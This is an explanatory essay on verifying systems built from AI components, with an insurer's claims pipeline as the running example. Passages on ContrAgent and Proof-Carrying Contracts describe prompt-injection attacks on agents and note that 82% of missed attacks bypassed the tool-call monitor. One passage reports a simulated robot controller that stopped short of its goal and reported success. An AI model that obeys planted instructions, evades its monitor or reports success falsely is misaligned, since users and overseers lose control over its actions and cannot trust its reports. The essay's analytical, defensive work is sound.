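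| With the monitor running, it stays within its limits | Proved for the simplified model |
| TaxiNet's estimates meet the assumption | Not proved; the chance of a violation comes from results on 11,108 images |
| A real aircraft moves as the model does | Assumed |

For both versions of the network tested, the measured chance of breaking the assumption approached 100% as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. In one set of results, when the aircraft was in the left-hand strip, the network placed it in the middle strip 68% of the time. The monitor would therefore abort most long journeys. That is tolerable on a taxiway, where the aircraft can stop, but it wouldn't be in the air.

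As the last row of the table shows, the monitor receives only the estimates, never the true position. This is enough in the model because the aircraft starts on the centre line and does exactly what the controller commands, so the commands alone determine its position. A real aircraft that slides on a wet taxiway could leave its limits without any forbidden estimate.

If the network is small enough, researchers can sometimes prove that it meets some of its requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) describe work on a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses networks with 300 hidden units each. They grouped similar inputs into regions and used a solver to prove properties that hold for every input in a region. The network always gives the right advice in 125 regions, and it never gives one particular kind of wrong advice in 52 others. Inputs outside these regions have no guarantee,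 so the system needs a guard that recognises them and responds safely.

The insurer could do a similar analysis on the ordinary software around its document reader. If the policy covers all of March and the reader misreads an invoice date of 3 March as 8 March, the payment will be the same. The analysis would show which mistakes can change a payment, and an auditor could report the rate of those mistakes separately.

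### Requirements that include what the neighbours need

Before buying a new payment agent, the insurer has to tell vendors more than "pay valid claims correctly", because the agent could break the other services' assumptions. For example, the document reader's contract covers at most 2,000 claims an hour. A payment agent that keeps resubmitting an unclear invoice until it gets a number could exceed that limit and void the reader's guarantee, even if every payment it makes is within its instructions.

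Damera and colleagues calculate the full requirement with an operation called the quotient. If C₁ is the contract for the whole system and C₂ is the joint contract of the parts already in place, the missing part needs to meet

$$C_1/C_2=(A,G),\quad\text{where}\quad A=A_1\cap G_2\ \text{ and }\ G=\neg A\cup(A_2\cap G_1)$$

The new part may assume that the existing parts meet their guarantees (G₂). It must ensure that the system meets its own guarantees (G₁) and that the existing parts' assumptions (A₂) stay true. People tend to forget this last requirement.

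Their experiment used a simulated warehouse robot that has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who walks across its path. The vision system, location system and motors were fixed, and each worked properly only if the robot didn't turn too fast. The researchers tested 384 designs for the missing part, the controller, against the calculated requirement and against one that described only the robot's mission and assumed the other parts were ideal.

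| | Mission only | Calculated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Designs accepted | 112 | 12 |
| Accepted designs that were unsafe when the neighbours were at their permitted worst | 88 | 0 |

The calculated requirement was strict enough that at least 12 safe designs failed it. But the mission-only tests could not have separated good designs from bad ones however long they ran, because they replaced the neighbours with perfect stand-ins that had no assumptions to break. Ordinary live tests didn't help much either. An unsafe design that a language model had picked from the menu completed 30 standard runs without a violation. When the researchers searched for a situation that put the neighbours at the edge of their contracts, the same design came within 0.14 metres of the worker and broke the distance rule in 6 of 22 runs.

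In another test, a controller spun faster than the location system could tolerate. It passed all the mission-only tests, but in all nine live runs the robot then stopped 0.26 metres from the dock and reported success.

The evidence comes from one simulated robot and one fairly small language model, which never wrote an acceptable controller itself and had to choose from the menu. The model also picked a safe design when given a plain-language description that listed the neighbours' limits, so much of the benefit may come from simply writing the limits down. The algebra makes it harder to miss a limit and shows what to change when a neighbour's contract changes.

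### Adding up failure rates

The insurer's services have measured failure rates, so it needs a version of this reasoning that works with probabilities. The basic fact is that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

$$\Pr(\text{any of the four fails})\le p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4$$

The chance that at least one service fails is no more than the sum of the services' failure rates, even if the failures are related. Suppose each of four services has passed 3,000 tests without a failure. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% for each failure rate, and these limits add up to 0.4%.

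The confidence levels don't carry over, though. Each limit comes from a method that can give a wrong limit up to 5% of the time, and those chances add up as well. All four limits are sure to hold together with only 80% confidence. To get 95% for the whole set, the auditor can allow each limit a 1.25% chance of being wrong:

$$p=1-0.0125^{1/3000}\approx 0.146\%$$

The four limits then add up to about 0.58%.

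The auditor can do much better if the four test samples are independent of each other. Instead of combining four separate limits, the auditor can ask how likely all 12,000 tests were to come out clean:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)^{3000}\le e^{-3000(p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4)}$$

If the four services' failure rates add up to 0.1% or more, the chance that every service passes all 3,000 of its tests is below 5%. So if they all pass, 0.1% is a valid 95% upper limit on the sum. Splitting the same total failure rate across four services doesn't make failures harder to find, because each service gets its own 3,000 tests.

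| Evidence, with no failures | Limit on the system's failure rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four 95% limits, added | 0.4% | At least 80% |
| Four 98.75% limits, added | 0.58% | At least 95% |
| Four independent samples, analysed together | 0.1% | 95% |
| 3,000 claims through the whole system | 0.1% | 95% |

The first three rows cover only failures inside the services, and they hold only if the auditor tested each service on the inputs that other services send it. Suppose the policy checker's testers used fields typed by claims handlers, who could read every date. In live use, the document reader returns "unreadable" for the date on 3% of claims, and the policy checker wrongly rejects a tenth of those. The checker's real failure rate is 0.3%, three times the limit, although it passed all 3,000 tests. The testers should have used the document reader's recorded outputs.

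Running whole claims, as in the last row, avoids this problem because it tests the connections as well, and it needs a quarter as many tests. But it doesn't detect mistakes that happened not to affect the outcome, and when something goes wrong it may not show which service was responsible. If the insurer replaces the document reader, all 3,000 results are out of date. With separate tests, it can keep the results for the other three services, provided the new reader's outputs resemble the old one's. An insurer that can afford both kinds of test should run both, with most of the separate tests on the services it expects to change.

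Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose probabilistic contracts for agents built on language models. Their example is a care robot. One layer checks its plan against the instructions and rules, a second checks whether the surroundings are ones in which the robot may act, and a third controls its movements. They multiply conditional probabilities, which for the insurer would begin

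$$\Pr(\text{reader right})\times\Pr(\text{checker right}\mid\text{reader right})\times\cdots$$

This gives the exact answer rather than just a limit, but someone has to measure how each part performs when the earlier parts have worked correctly.

They also discuss services that share one model. If the services tend to fail on the same claims, the sum overstates the system's failure rate, so it is too cautious but still valid. (One of the paper's formulas is wrong in exactly this case. It adds the chance of each pair of layers failing together and presents the result as a lower limit on safety. If all three layers fail together on 10% of runs and never otherwise, the system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 100%.)

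Bensalem and colleagues describe their proposal as unfinished. The steps in an agent's run depend on each other, so an auditor can't treat 3,000 steps as 3,000 independent tests. The framework also covers only a single agent, and they say the most urgent extension is to several agents. The insurer's four services would need that extension.

### A property with a known law of addition

A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever every part has it and the designer joins the parts by permitted rules. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, comes close to being compositional.

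Suppose the insurer publishes the average repair cost for its drivers every month. Someone who knows all the other claims could work out one driver's from the average. The insurer can prevent this by adding random noise to the published figure. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one driver's records, and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

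With ε = 0.1, including a driver's records changes the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

If the insurer publishes two figures, with privacy levels ε₁ and ε₂, the pair is private at level ε₁ + ε₂. This is because the chance of getting results a and b is the chance of a times the chance of b given a. Including the driver changes the chance of a by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the chance of b given a by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). Twelve monthly figures at 0.1 each add up to 1.2, so including the driver could change the chance of a given set of twelve results by a factor of up to 3.3. The insurer can set a total in advance and stop publishing when it reaches that total.

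A sharper rule gives a smaller total for large numbers of releases. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 add up to 10 under the simple rule, but only to about 1.8 under the sharper one if the definition allows an extra probability of one in a million.

Differential privacy combines well because its definition makes no assumption about what the recipient knows or does with the result, so another service can't invalidate the guarantee by violating one. The composition law still holds if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. But it covers only releases that meet the definition, so no privacy budget accounts for a payment agent that emails out a driver's file. There is no comparable law for paying claims correctly, because whether a payment is correct depends on what the other services sent.

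### Certifying parts before anyone knows where they will go

Aviation and carmaking have both had to decide how much of a part's safety assessment can be reused when the part goes into another system. Their answers are written assume-guarantee contracts.

Older aircraft had a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share the same computers, which saves weight but means that one program could interfere with another. The US standards body RTCA published guidance for such systems, DO-297, in 2005. It lets a regulator accept the evidence in stages: first a module such as a computer with its operating system, then each application, then the combined system, and finally its installation in an aircraft. Separate steps cover changing a module and reusing it elsewhere. A supplier that reuses an accepted module can also reuse its evidence, but has to show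 that the new aircraft respects the module's recorded limits. Acceptance of a module isn't permission to fly it. (Aviation's integration audits are a subject of their own.)

This works largely because of partitioning. The operating system gives each application fixed memory and fixed time slots, so a faulty maintenance program can't take either from the program that manages the flight.

A chip maker may not know which cars will use its chip. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets the supplier develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes which safety requirements the chip must meet and how the rest of the car will behave, for example that the car will cut the power within a certain time if the chip signals a fault. It records these assumptions, and the carmaker must check them against the actual car. If the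 car takes too long to cut the power, someone has to change the car or the chip, or show that the difference is harmless.

The vendor of a document reader could do the same, and the contract for motor claims is a start. An insurer that receives invoices in Welsh would see at once that the audit doesn't apply. Partitioning transfers less well because the services still have to pass text to each other, even if the insurer gives each one its own memory and permissions, and a language model may treat some of that text as an instruction.

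In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, Enyedi (2026) proposes something similar for software that AI assembles. People would review and certify reusable modules with explicit contracts, and AI agents would build only from those. But reuse also spreads faults. One of Enyedi's examples is XZ Utils, a compression tool that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on. A contributor who had gradually won the maintainers' trust planted a backdoor in it. The people running a repository would need a way to tell every user quickly that a certificate no longer holds.

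### Contracts for language-model agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, the most thoroughly tested of the 2026 proposals. ContrAgent applies a contract to an agent's tool calls, which might require approval before any refund and forbid refunds above $42. Software converts the contract into a small state machine that checks each call before it runs, so an attempt to refund $50 never reaches the payment system. The check uses no language model, and the same calls always get the same verdict. The contract can also include assumptions, for example that the approval service gives valid answers, which let an investigator distinguish the agent's failures from those of its surroundings.

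The researchers tested it on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Some tasks broke the written procedure, and the agent should have refused them.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure written in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

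With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence that rules about tool calls belong in software rather than in a prompt. However, the test favored ContrAgent, because the researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

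A contract about tool calls can't catch a mistake that doesn't show up in them. In tests with hidden instructions, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent told the user. For the insurer, a contract could stop the payment agent from paying before the policy checker has answered. But if the reader agent had returned the wrong total, the payment would look normal. Xiao and colleagues check that the contracts in a collection don't conflict, but they describe their work as only a first step towards composing contracts.

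*Proof-Carrying Contracts* goes further. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require an agent to supply a mathematical proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock holds the credentials, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. Let C be the agreed conditions, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting from state s, could pass through or end in state s′. The agent has to prove, for every starting state consistent with what it can see, that

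$$\forall s'\quad D(i,s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')$$

In one example, an AI travel agent has a budget of €2,000, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent can't prove that the call meets these conditions, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to detect the attack.

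Their most relevant result for separate audits is about reusable modules. If one team proves facts about a payment module and another proves facts about a booking module, the proofs still hold when an agent uses both, as long as running either module never changes the other in a way that the other's proof didn't allow for. For example, a merchant may charge the account for an earlier payment while a booking is in progress. This is harmless if the payment module's proof allowed for charges arriving while the module waits, but otherwise it can invalidate the proof. The payment module also has to record each instruction before sending it and keep the record if the request times out, because the merchant may already have charged the account.

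The guarantee holds for any agent, including a malicious one, but the proof assumes that the description of each tool covers everything the tool can do, that the records match the world, and that the conditions express what people wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. When a condition needs judgement, the parties appoint an "expert", which can be a language model, and its answer counts as true. The insurer's document reader would be such an expert. If it read £2,400 as £4,400, the payment agent could supply a valid proof for an overpayment. So far the system has covered only one agent under one contract, and its designers leave practical tests to later work.

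### Whether AI makes verified components cheaper

Because proofs are expensive to write, verification has mostly been limited to small, critical programs. Enyedi's examples are seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and CompCert, a verified compiler. Enyedi considers such proofs too expensive for the vast majority of modules.

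That judgement is probably already out of date for writing the proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is removing the effort this takes, and mention a 2026 project in which a language model developed a substantial proof that a compiler is correct. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a small program can check them, so the person who relies on a proof doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it, and failed attempts do no harm. But nobody in this work has measured what it now takes to produce a verified component, including people's time. In a system that needs a proof for every call, the time to find one also matters, since a request can expire while the agent is still searching.

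The remaining work is harder to reduce. Someone has to write the specification and check that it matches what the insurer wants, and an AI that drafts it can misunderstand the insurer as easily as a person can. Ciliberto and colleagues cite earlier research in which verified systems failed because of errors in their specifications or in outside components. A proof about the payment software also depends on how the bank behaves, which only evidence from the bank can establish.

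Making proofs easier to produce would help the insurer most with the ordinary software around its AI services. The insurer could prove that the system never pays a claim twice, that no payment goes out before the policy checker returns a result, and that the document reader's output is always in a format the policy checker accepts. These proofs would not make the document reader more accurate or show how often it misreads an invoice.

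## Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

Even if the insurer proves everything it wants to about its ordinary software and each AI service gets a clean audit, the whole system could still do something no auditor warned about. This can happen in four ways.

| Cause | Example from the claims system | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Combined capabilities | One service can change a garage's bank details and another can pay approved claims, so together they can pay a thief | Checking all the capabilities together |
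| Properties that don't compose | Two services each keep fraud investigations secret, but reveal them once someone connects them | A stricter property, or an analysis of the connected system |
| False assumptions at a boundary | The insurer reuses its motor reader for home claims, where totals are larger than the reader can store | Comparing each assumption with the new surroundings |
| Goals that no component was given | Every service does its job, but nobody made any of them responsible for reaching a decision | Writing down goals for the whole system and assigning each one |

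Real failures often have more than one of these causes, but distinguishing the causes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Two safe capabilities and one forbidden result

Suppose the insurer adds a chat assistant that helps garages update their bank details. Its auditor confirms that it can't move money. The payment agent can pay any approved claim to the account on file, but can't change that account. Together, the two services can send money to an account that nobody approved, which neither can do alone. A thief posing as the garage waits until a claims handler has approved the £1,900, then asks the chat assistant to replace the garage's account with the thief's, and the payment agent sends the money there.

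Spera (2026) proved a theorem about cases like this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A capability is anything a system can do, and a rule lists the capabilities that together make another one available. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can do if it starts with A and applies the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing from a list of forbidden results.

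The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three items and one rule. Let u₁ be changing a payee's details, u₂ issuing an approved payment, and f paying an account that nobody approved. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Since the rule needs both,

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

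Only the last of these contains f, so each capability is safe alone and the pair is not.

Sound services can combine into an unsound system only if some rule needs two or more preconditions to hold at once. If every rule has a single precondition, anything the combined system can do follows by a chain of steps from one starting capability, and an auditor who checked the service with that capability would have found it.

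Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians and computer scientists knew of the same effect in older formal systems, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine permissions. Accountants also guard against such combinations by not letting the employee who edits supplier records send payments. The paper adds a version for AI agents and their tools, with a method of searching for dangerous combinations. The theorem also applies to misuse, since someone can combine individually safe models to do harm that none of them could do alone.

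### Searching for dangerous combinations

The search finds everything the connected system can do, called its closure. Each rule has a counter that starts at the number of its preconditions. The program starts with a list of the system's capabilities. It removes them one at a time and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs the capability. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds that rule's result to the list. It stops when the list is empty, and the system is unsafe if the search has found a forbidden result.

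Suppose the chat assistant has no function for changing bank details but can edit customer records, and under a second rule, editing records allows it to change a payee. The program starts with two capabilities, editing records and issuing payments. Editing records lowers the second rule's counter to zero, which adds changing a payee to the list. Issuing payments lowers the first rule's counter from two to one, and changing a payee lowers it to zero. The program therefore finds the forbidden payment, although nobody had listed changing a payee among the system's capabilities.

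With n capabilities and m rules of at most k preconditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to three preconditions each, that is about 16,000 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

Spera's other complexity results are less reliable. One is that detecting whether any new capability emerges from a combination is P-complete, which means that using many processors at once probably can't make it dramatically faster. Spera presents this as a formal reason why audits of separate components are insufficient, but it concerns the speed of a calculation that is already fast.

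Another result concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one capability is removed. An auditor can easily check whether a given set is one of these by computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each capability left out in turn. A set of ten capabilities takes 11 runs. The paper says this problem is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as many famously difficult problems, but that can't be right unless P = NP. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be hard, because there may be too many. If a forbidden result has 20 preconditions and the system can meet each one in two ways, there are 2^20 minimal unsafe sets, or about a million.

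The paper also claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that adding one to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. Its own three-item example contradicts this. Adding the ability to issue payments gains one item if the set is empty, but two if the set already contains the ability to change a payee. The paper relies on this claim for its guarantee about a shortcut method of choosing which capabilities to add, so that guarantee fails too. The main theorem and the closure algorithm don't depend on either mistake.

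Spera measured how common joint dependencies are in 900 multi-step tasks from two public benchmarks for AI agents that use tools. In 42.6% of the tasks (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other), at least one step needed several earlier results at once. A map of a system that shows only one-to-one dependencies will therefore often be wrong. Most joint dependencies are harmless, such as a travel agent needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the 42.6% figure is not an estimate of how often combinations are dangerous.

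The 42.6% figure is tentative even as a measure of joint dependencies. For the first benchmark, Spera used an automatic rule to determine which steps counted, and people checked only a tenth of the tasks in each benchmark. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks. Spera also reports that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, which is a reason to want an outside replication.

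### Adding a rule for the whole system

Spera concludes that developers who check components separately and then connect them have "no formal guarantee of system-level safety". This is true if the checks concern only what each part can do alone, but not if they follow the assume-guarantee rules, which start from a property of the whole system and derive what each part has to ensure.

For the stolen £1,900, the property might be that money goes only to the account a claims handler approved along with the claim. The insurer can enforce this by storing the account number with the approval and having ordinary software block the payment if the number has changed. An auditor can check that software without examining the chat assistant, and the result holds whatever the assistant does. In the theorem's terms, the insurer has removed the rule that led from u₁ and u₂ to f.

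Spera's remedy also checks the whole system, since it computes the closure of all the services' capabilities together. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the paper's title suggests. Both approaches need someone to specify what the system must never do and to know how its parts interact.

That knowledge is the weak point of the closure method, because the program finds only combinations that follow from rules someone has written down or extracted from records. If nobody thought of the link between editing records and changing a payee, the insurer gets a clean result. The model also has no natural way to express a sensible precaution such as holding payments for two days after a change of account, because it treats a capability as either present or absent and never lets it expire.

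### Secrets that leak when services are connected

Combining capabilities is dangerous because the whole can do things that no part can do alone. Secrets can leak even when every message goes where the designer intended.

Researchers on military computers found in the 1980s that connecting secure systems can produce an insecure one. They wanted machines that could handle secret and unclassified information together without revealing the secrets to people who lacked clearance. In *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) describe one definition of this kind of security, called deducibility security. A system meets it if nothing an uncleared user sees lets them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. Brackin, Foley and colleagues judge this a good definition for a complete system, but show that two systems can each meet it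 while the system formed by connecting them does not.

For example, let a be 1 if a driver is under investigation for fraud and 0 otherwise. A scrambling service draws a random bit r and gives it to the fraud team. It then takes a and another secret bit b, and publishes 1 if an odd number of a, b and r are 1, and 0 otherwise. Since r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the published bit reveals nothing about a or b. A second service passes secret messages between members of the fraud team and publishes nothing, so it can't leak anything either.

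Now someone connects them, so that the message service carries r back to the scrambler as b. The two copies of r cancel out.

| Under investigation (a) | Random bit (r) | Published bit if b is 0 | Published bit if b is r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the published bit always equals a, so anyone can see who is under investigation. Both services still work as designed, and no secret message goes to an uncleared person.

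The algebra of contracts doesn't help here, because a contract classifies each run separately as permitted or forbidden. A single run can't show whether a published 1 is a leak, because that depends on what the system would have published if the secret had been different.

Daryl McCullough, a researcher on the Romulus project, had studied the problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988). The solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reported that systems with this property keep it when connected. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) later proved McCullough's conjecture that connected systems also keep an older secrecy property, non-interference, if there is no feedback. It also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves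 non-interference.

Feedback means that a service's output returns to its input, as r does in the example. AI services often form such loops, for instance when a payment agent asks a document reader to reread an invoice. An auditor checking whether the connected system leaks secrets should start with those loops.

### Fair decisions that add up to unfair ones

Cynthia Dwork, who helped to introduce differential privacy, found that fairness combines much less well. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. If D(u, v) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is each person's chance of a positive result, then

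$$|p_u-p_v|\le D(u,v)$$

Two equally qualified people have D = 0 for a job advertisement, so they should have the same chance of seeing it.

Suppose a website can show each visitor one advertisement. A seller of household goods and an employer each decide whether to bid, and the seller wins if both do. Visitors A and B are equally qualified for the employer's job, but A is much more likely to buy household goods. Each advertiser treats A and B fairly by the standard of its own task.

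| | Visitor A | Visitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the seller bids | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the employer bids | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of seeing the job advertisement | 10% | 40% |

Visitor A sees the job advertisement only when the seller doesn't bid and the employer does, which happens 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. For visitor B, the figure is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for practically any two tasks, there are advertisers who are fair separately but unfair together, whatever rule the website uses to choose between them.

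They also give a remedy, in which the website first picks an advertiser at random, without looking at the visitor, and then lets that advertiser decide. With a coin toss, both visitors see the job advertisement 25% of the time. But the space is empty more often, because if the chosen advertiser declines, the website doesn't ask the other one. Visitor A now sees an advertisement 65% of the time instead of 90%.

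Fairness can also fail when several services make the same kind of decision. Suppose two college applicants differ by 0.1 in ability, and each college admits the stronger one with a 30% chance and the weaker one with a 20% chance. Each college is just within the fairness limit, because the gap in chances equals the gap in ability. If both apply to two such colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 51% and 36%, a gap of 15 points. The problem disappears when everyone's chances are high enough. If the chances at each college are 60% and 50%, the applicants' chances of getting into at least one are 84% and 75%, a gap of nine points. Dwork and Ilvento show that combinations of fair colleges stay fair if every applicant has at least a 50% chance at each one.

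Because fraud flags are rare, an insurer that investigates any driver flagged by either of two scorers widens the gap between drivers' chances of being investigated. If one driver has a 2% chance of a flag from each scorer and another has a 1% chance, adding the second scorer nearly doubles that gap.

Many fairness tests compare group averages, which can give misleading results in both directions. Suppose every member of one group has a 75% chance of admission, while half of another group has a 100% chance and half has 50%. The averages are equal. After two applications, the average chance of at least one admission is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second, so the process fails the test even though individuals' chances have moved closer together.

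The opposite mistake is more worrying. Suppose the seller of household goods bids heavily for new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see its job advertisement and bids more for women in general. The advertisement then reaches more women without children, and men and women see it at equal rates on average, but mothers still don't see it. The employer may not be allowed to collect data on who has children, in which case an audit of its own system couldn't find the gap. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately is not a safe way to judge whether a system is fair.

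### Bugs around verified software

The theorems on secrecy and fairness concern parts that work exactly as their designers intended. In practice, parts also depend on assumptions about their surroundings, and some of those assumptions are false.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for cases where sound parts made an unsound whole in software with some of the best guarantees available. It examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof that its computers coordinate correctly. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

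| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to networks, disks and users | 11 |
| Tools that run and report the proofs | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The proved coordination protocols | 0 |

It is impressive that the researchers found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of looking. Users of four mature systems without proofs had reported 12 such bugs in a single year. The researchers warn against comparing the counts directly, since those four systems are larger and do far more, but the proofs do seem to have worked where they applied.

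Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from simple false assumptions. The code for one Verdi server relied on each request arriving over the network in one piece, so the server crashed when it received half of one. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Another Verdi server crashed when a computer that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, because the proof didn't cover how much memory the program would need.

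Another bug resembles the invoice with hidden instructions. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks in users' text, so a user could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. Programmers can fix this completely, for example by sending the length of each piece of text before the text itself. No equally reliable fix exists for a language model that reads invoices.

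The bugs in the proof tools could have been the most damaging. One tool in IronFleet stopped reading the verifier's output at the line reporting no errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. If the prover crashed, the tool would approve any program. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because it included the wrong libraries.

Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but the findings suggest that an auditor of verified software should focus on the specification, the connecting code and the tools. These were typically a few hundred lines each, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed at these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. If the insurer proves that its software never pays a claim twice, its auditor should next examine what happens when the bank's reply gets lost.

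### Ariane 5

An assumption can also be true for years and become false when someone reuses the part that depends on it. On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement and sends them to the main computer. Its developers had found seven variables that could cause an error if they grew too large for the program to convert into whole numbers. To limit the processor's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of those three depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much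 faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, that variable became too large to convert.

The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, and switching to a backup makes sense for those. But the backup ran the same software and failed at almost the same moment.

The calculation that failed wasn't needed. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while afterwards so that a late pause in the countdown wouldn't mean restarting the alignment. Ariane 4 had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the developers left it in because changing working software seemed unwise.

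By the usual standard of a component audit, the supplier did nothing wrong. It followed its specification, and the unit's physical durability was tested beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

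Tests of the whole flight control system could have found it too. The engineers ran many simulated flights with much of the real equipment, but used software stand-ins for the two inertial reference units. They had originally planned to include the real electronics and changed their minds in 1992. The Board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that the units' own tests, or their record on Ariane 4, had settled the matter. Among the Board's proposals in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is a complete simulation before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible. The Board also wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its limits. (In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, some of the false assumptions concerned the pilots.)

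An insurer that moves its document reader from motor to home claims is in a similar position to the Ariane engineers. If the reader can only store totals of up to £99,999, it has never failed on a car repair, but its record on motor claims doesn't show whether it can handle a house that costs £240,000 to rebuild.

Even a list of tested conditions can mislead if nobody tested them together. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) give the example of an obstacle detector that engineers have assessed in rain and in low light. The two assessments don't show that it works on a rainy night. Suppose 20% of the insurer's claims include a crooked photo, 2% have an invoice that runs onto a second page, and the two features are independent. Only about 12 claims in a sample of 3,000 will have both. If the reader gets all 12 right, the upper limit on its failure rate for such claims is still 22%.

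### Goals that nobody assigned

On Ariane 5, someone made a false assumption. In other cases, nobody assumes anything false, but no part is responsible for something the whole system should do.

Suppose a driver's only copy of an invoice is too smudged to read. The document reader returns "unreadable", and the payment agent asks for the invoice again. The driver sends the same copy and gets the same reply, possibly for months. Both services meet their contracts every time. The insurer wants every claim to get a decision, but no single service is responsible for that, so no component audit tests for it.

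One of the specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was of this kind. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet's code was written to carry out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers removed the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission, and that the application using their software could remove duplicates instead. That is reasonable if the application's developers know about it, but the researchers say most would assume that IronFleet removes duplicates, in which case a payment could go out twice.

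The researchers suggest removing a function from a program and checking whether the proof still passes. If it does, nothing in the specification required that function. The insurer could run a similar test by copying its claims system, switching off the check for duplicate claims and repeating every component audit. If every audit still passes, none of them would catch a claim being paid twice. The insurer could do the same with the message that tells a driver why a claim failed, or the one that sends a stuck claim to a person.

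This test finds only goals that some part of the system already serves. It can't find the problem with the smudged invoice, because no function handles smudged invoices and so there is nothing to switch off. To find it, someone has to follow a whole claim from the driver's upload to the final letter and ask at each step what happens if the next service can't continue.

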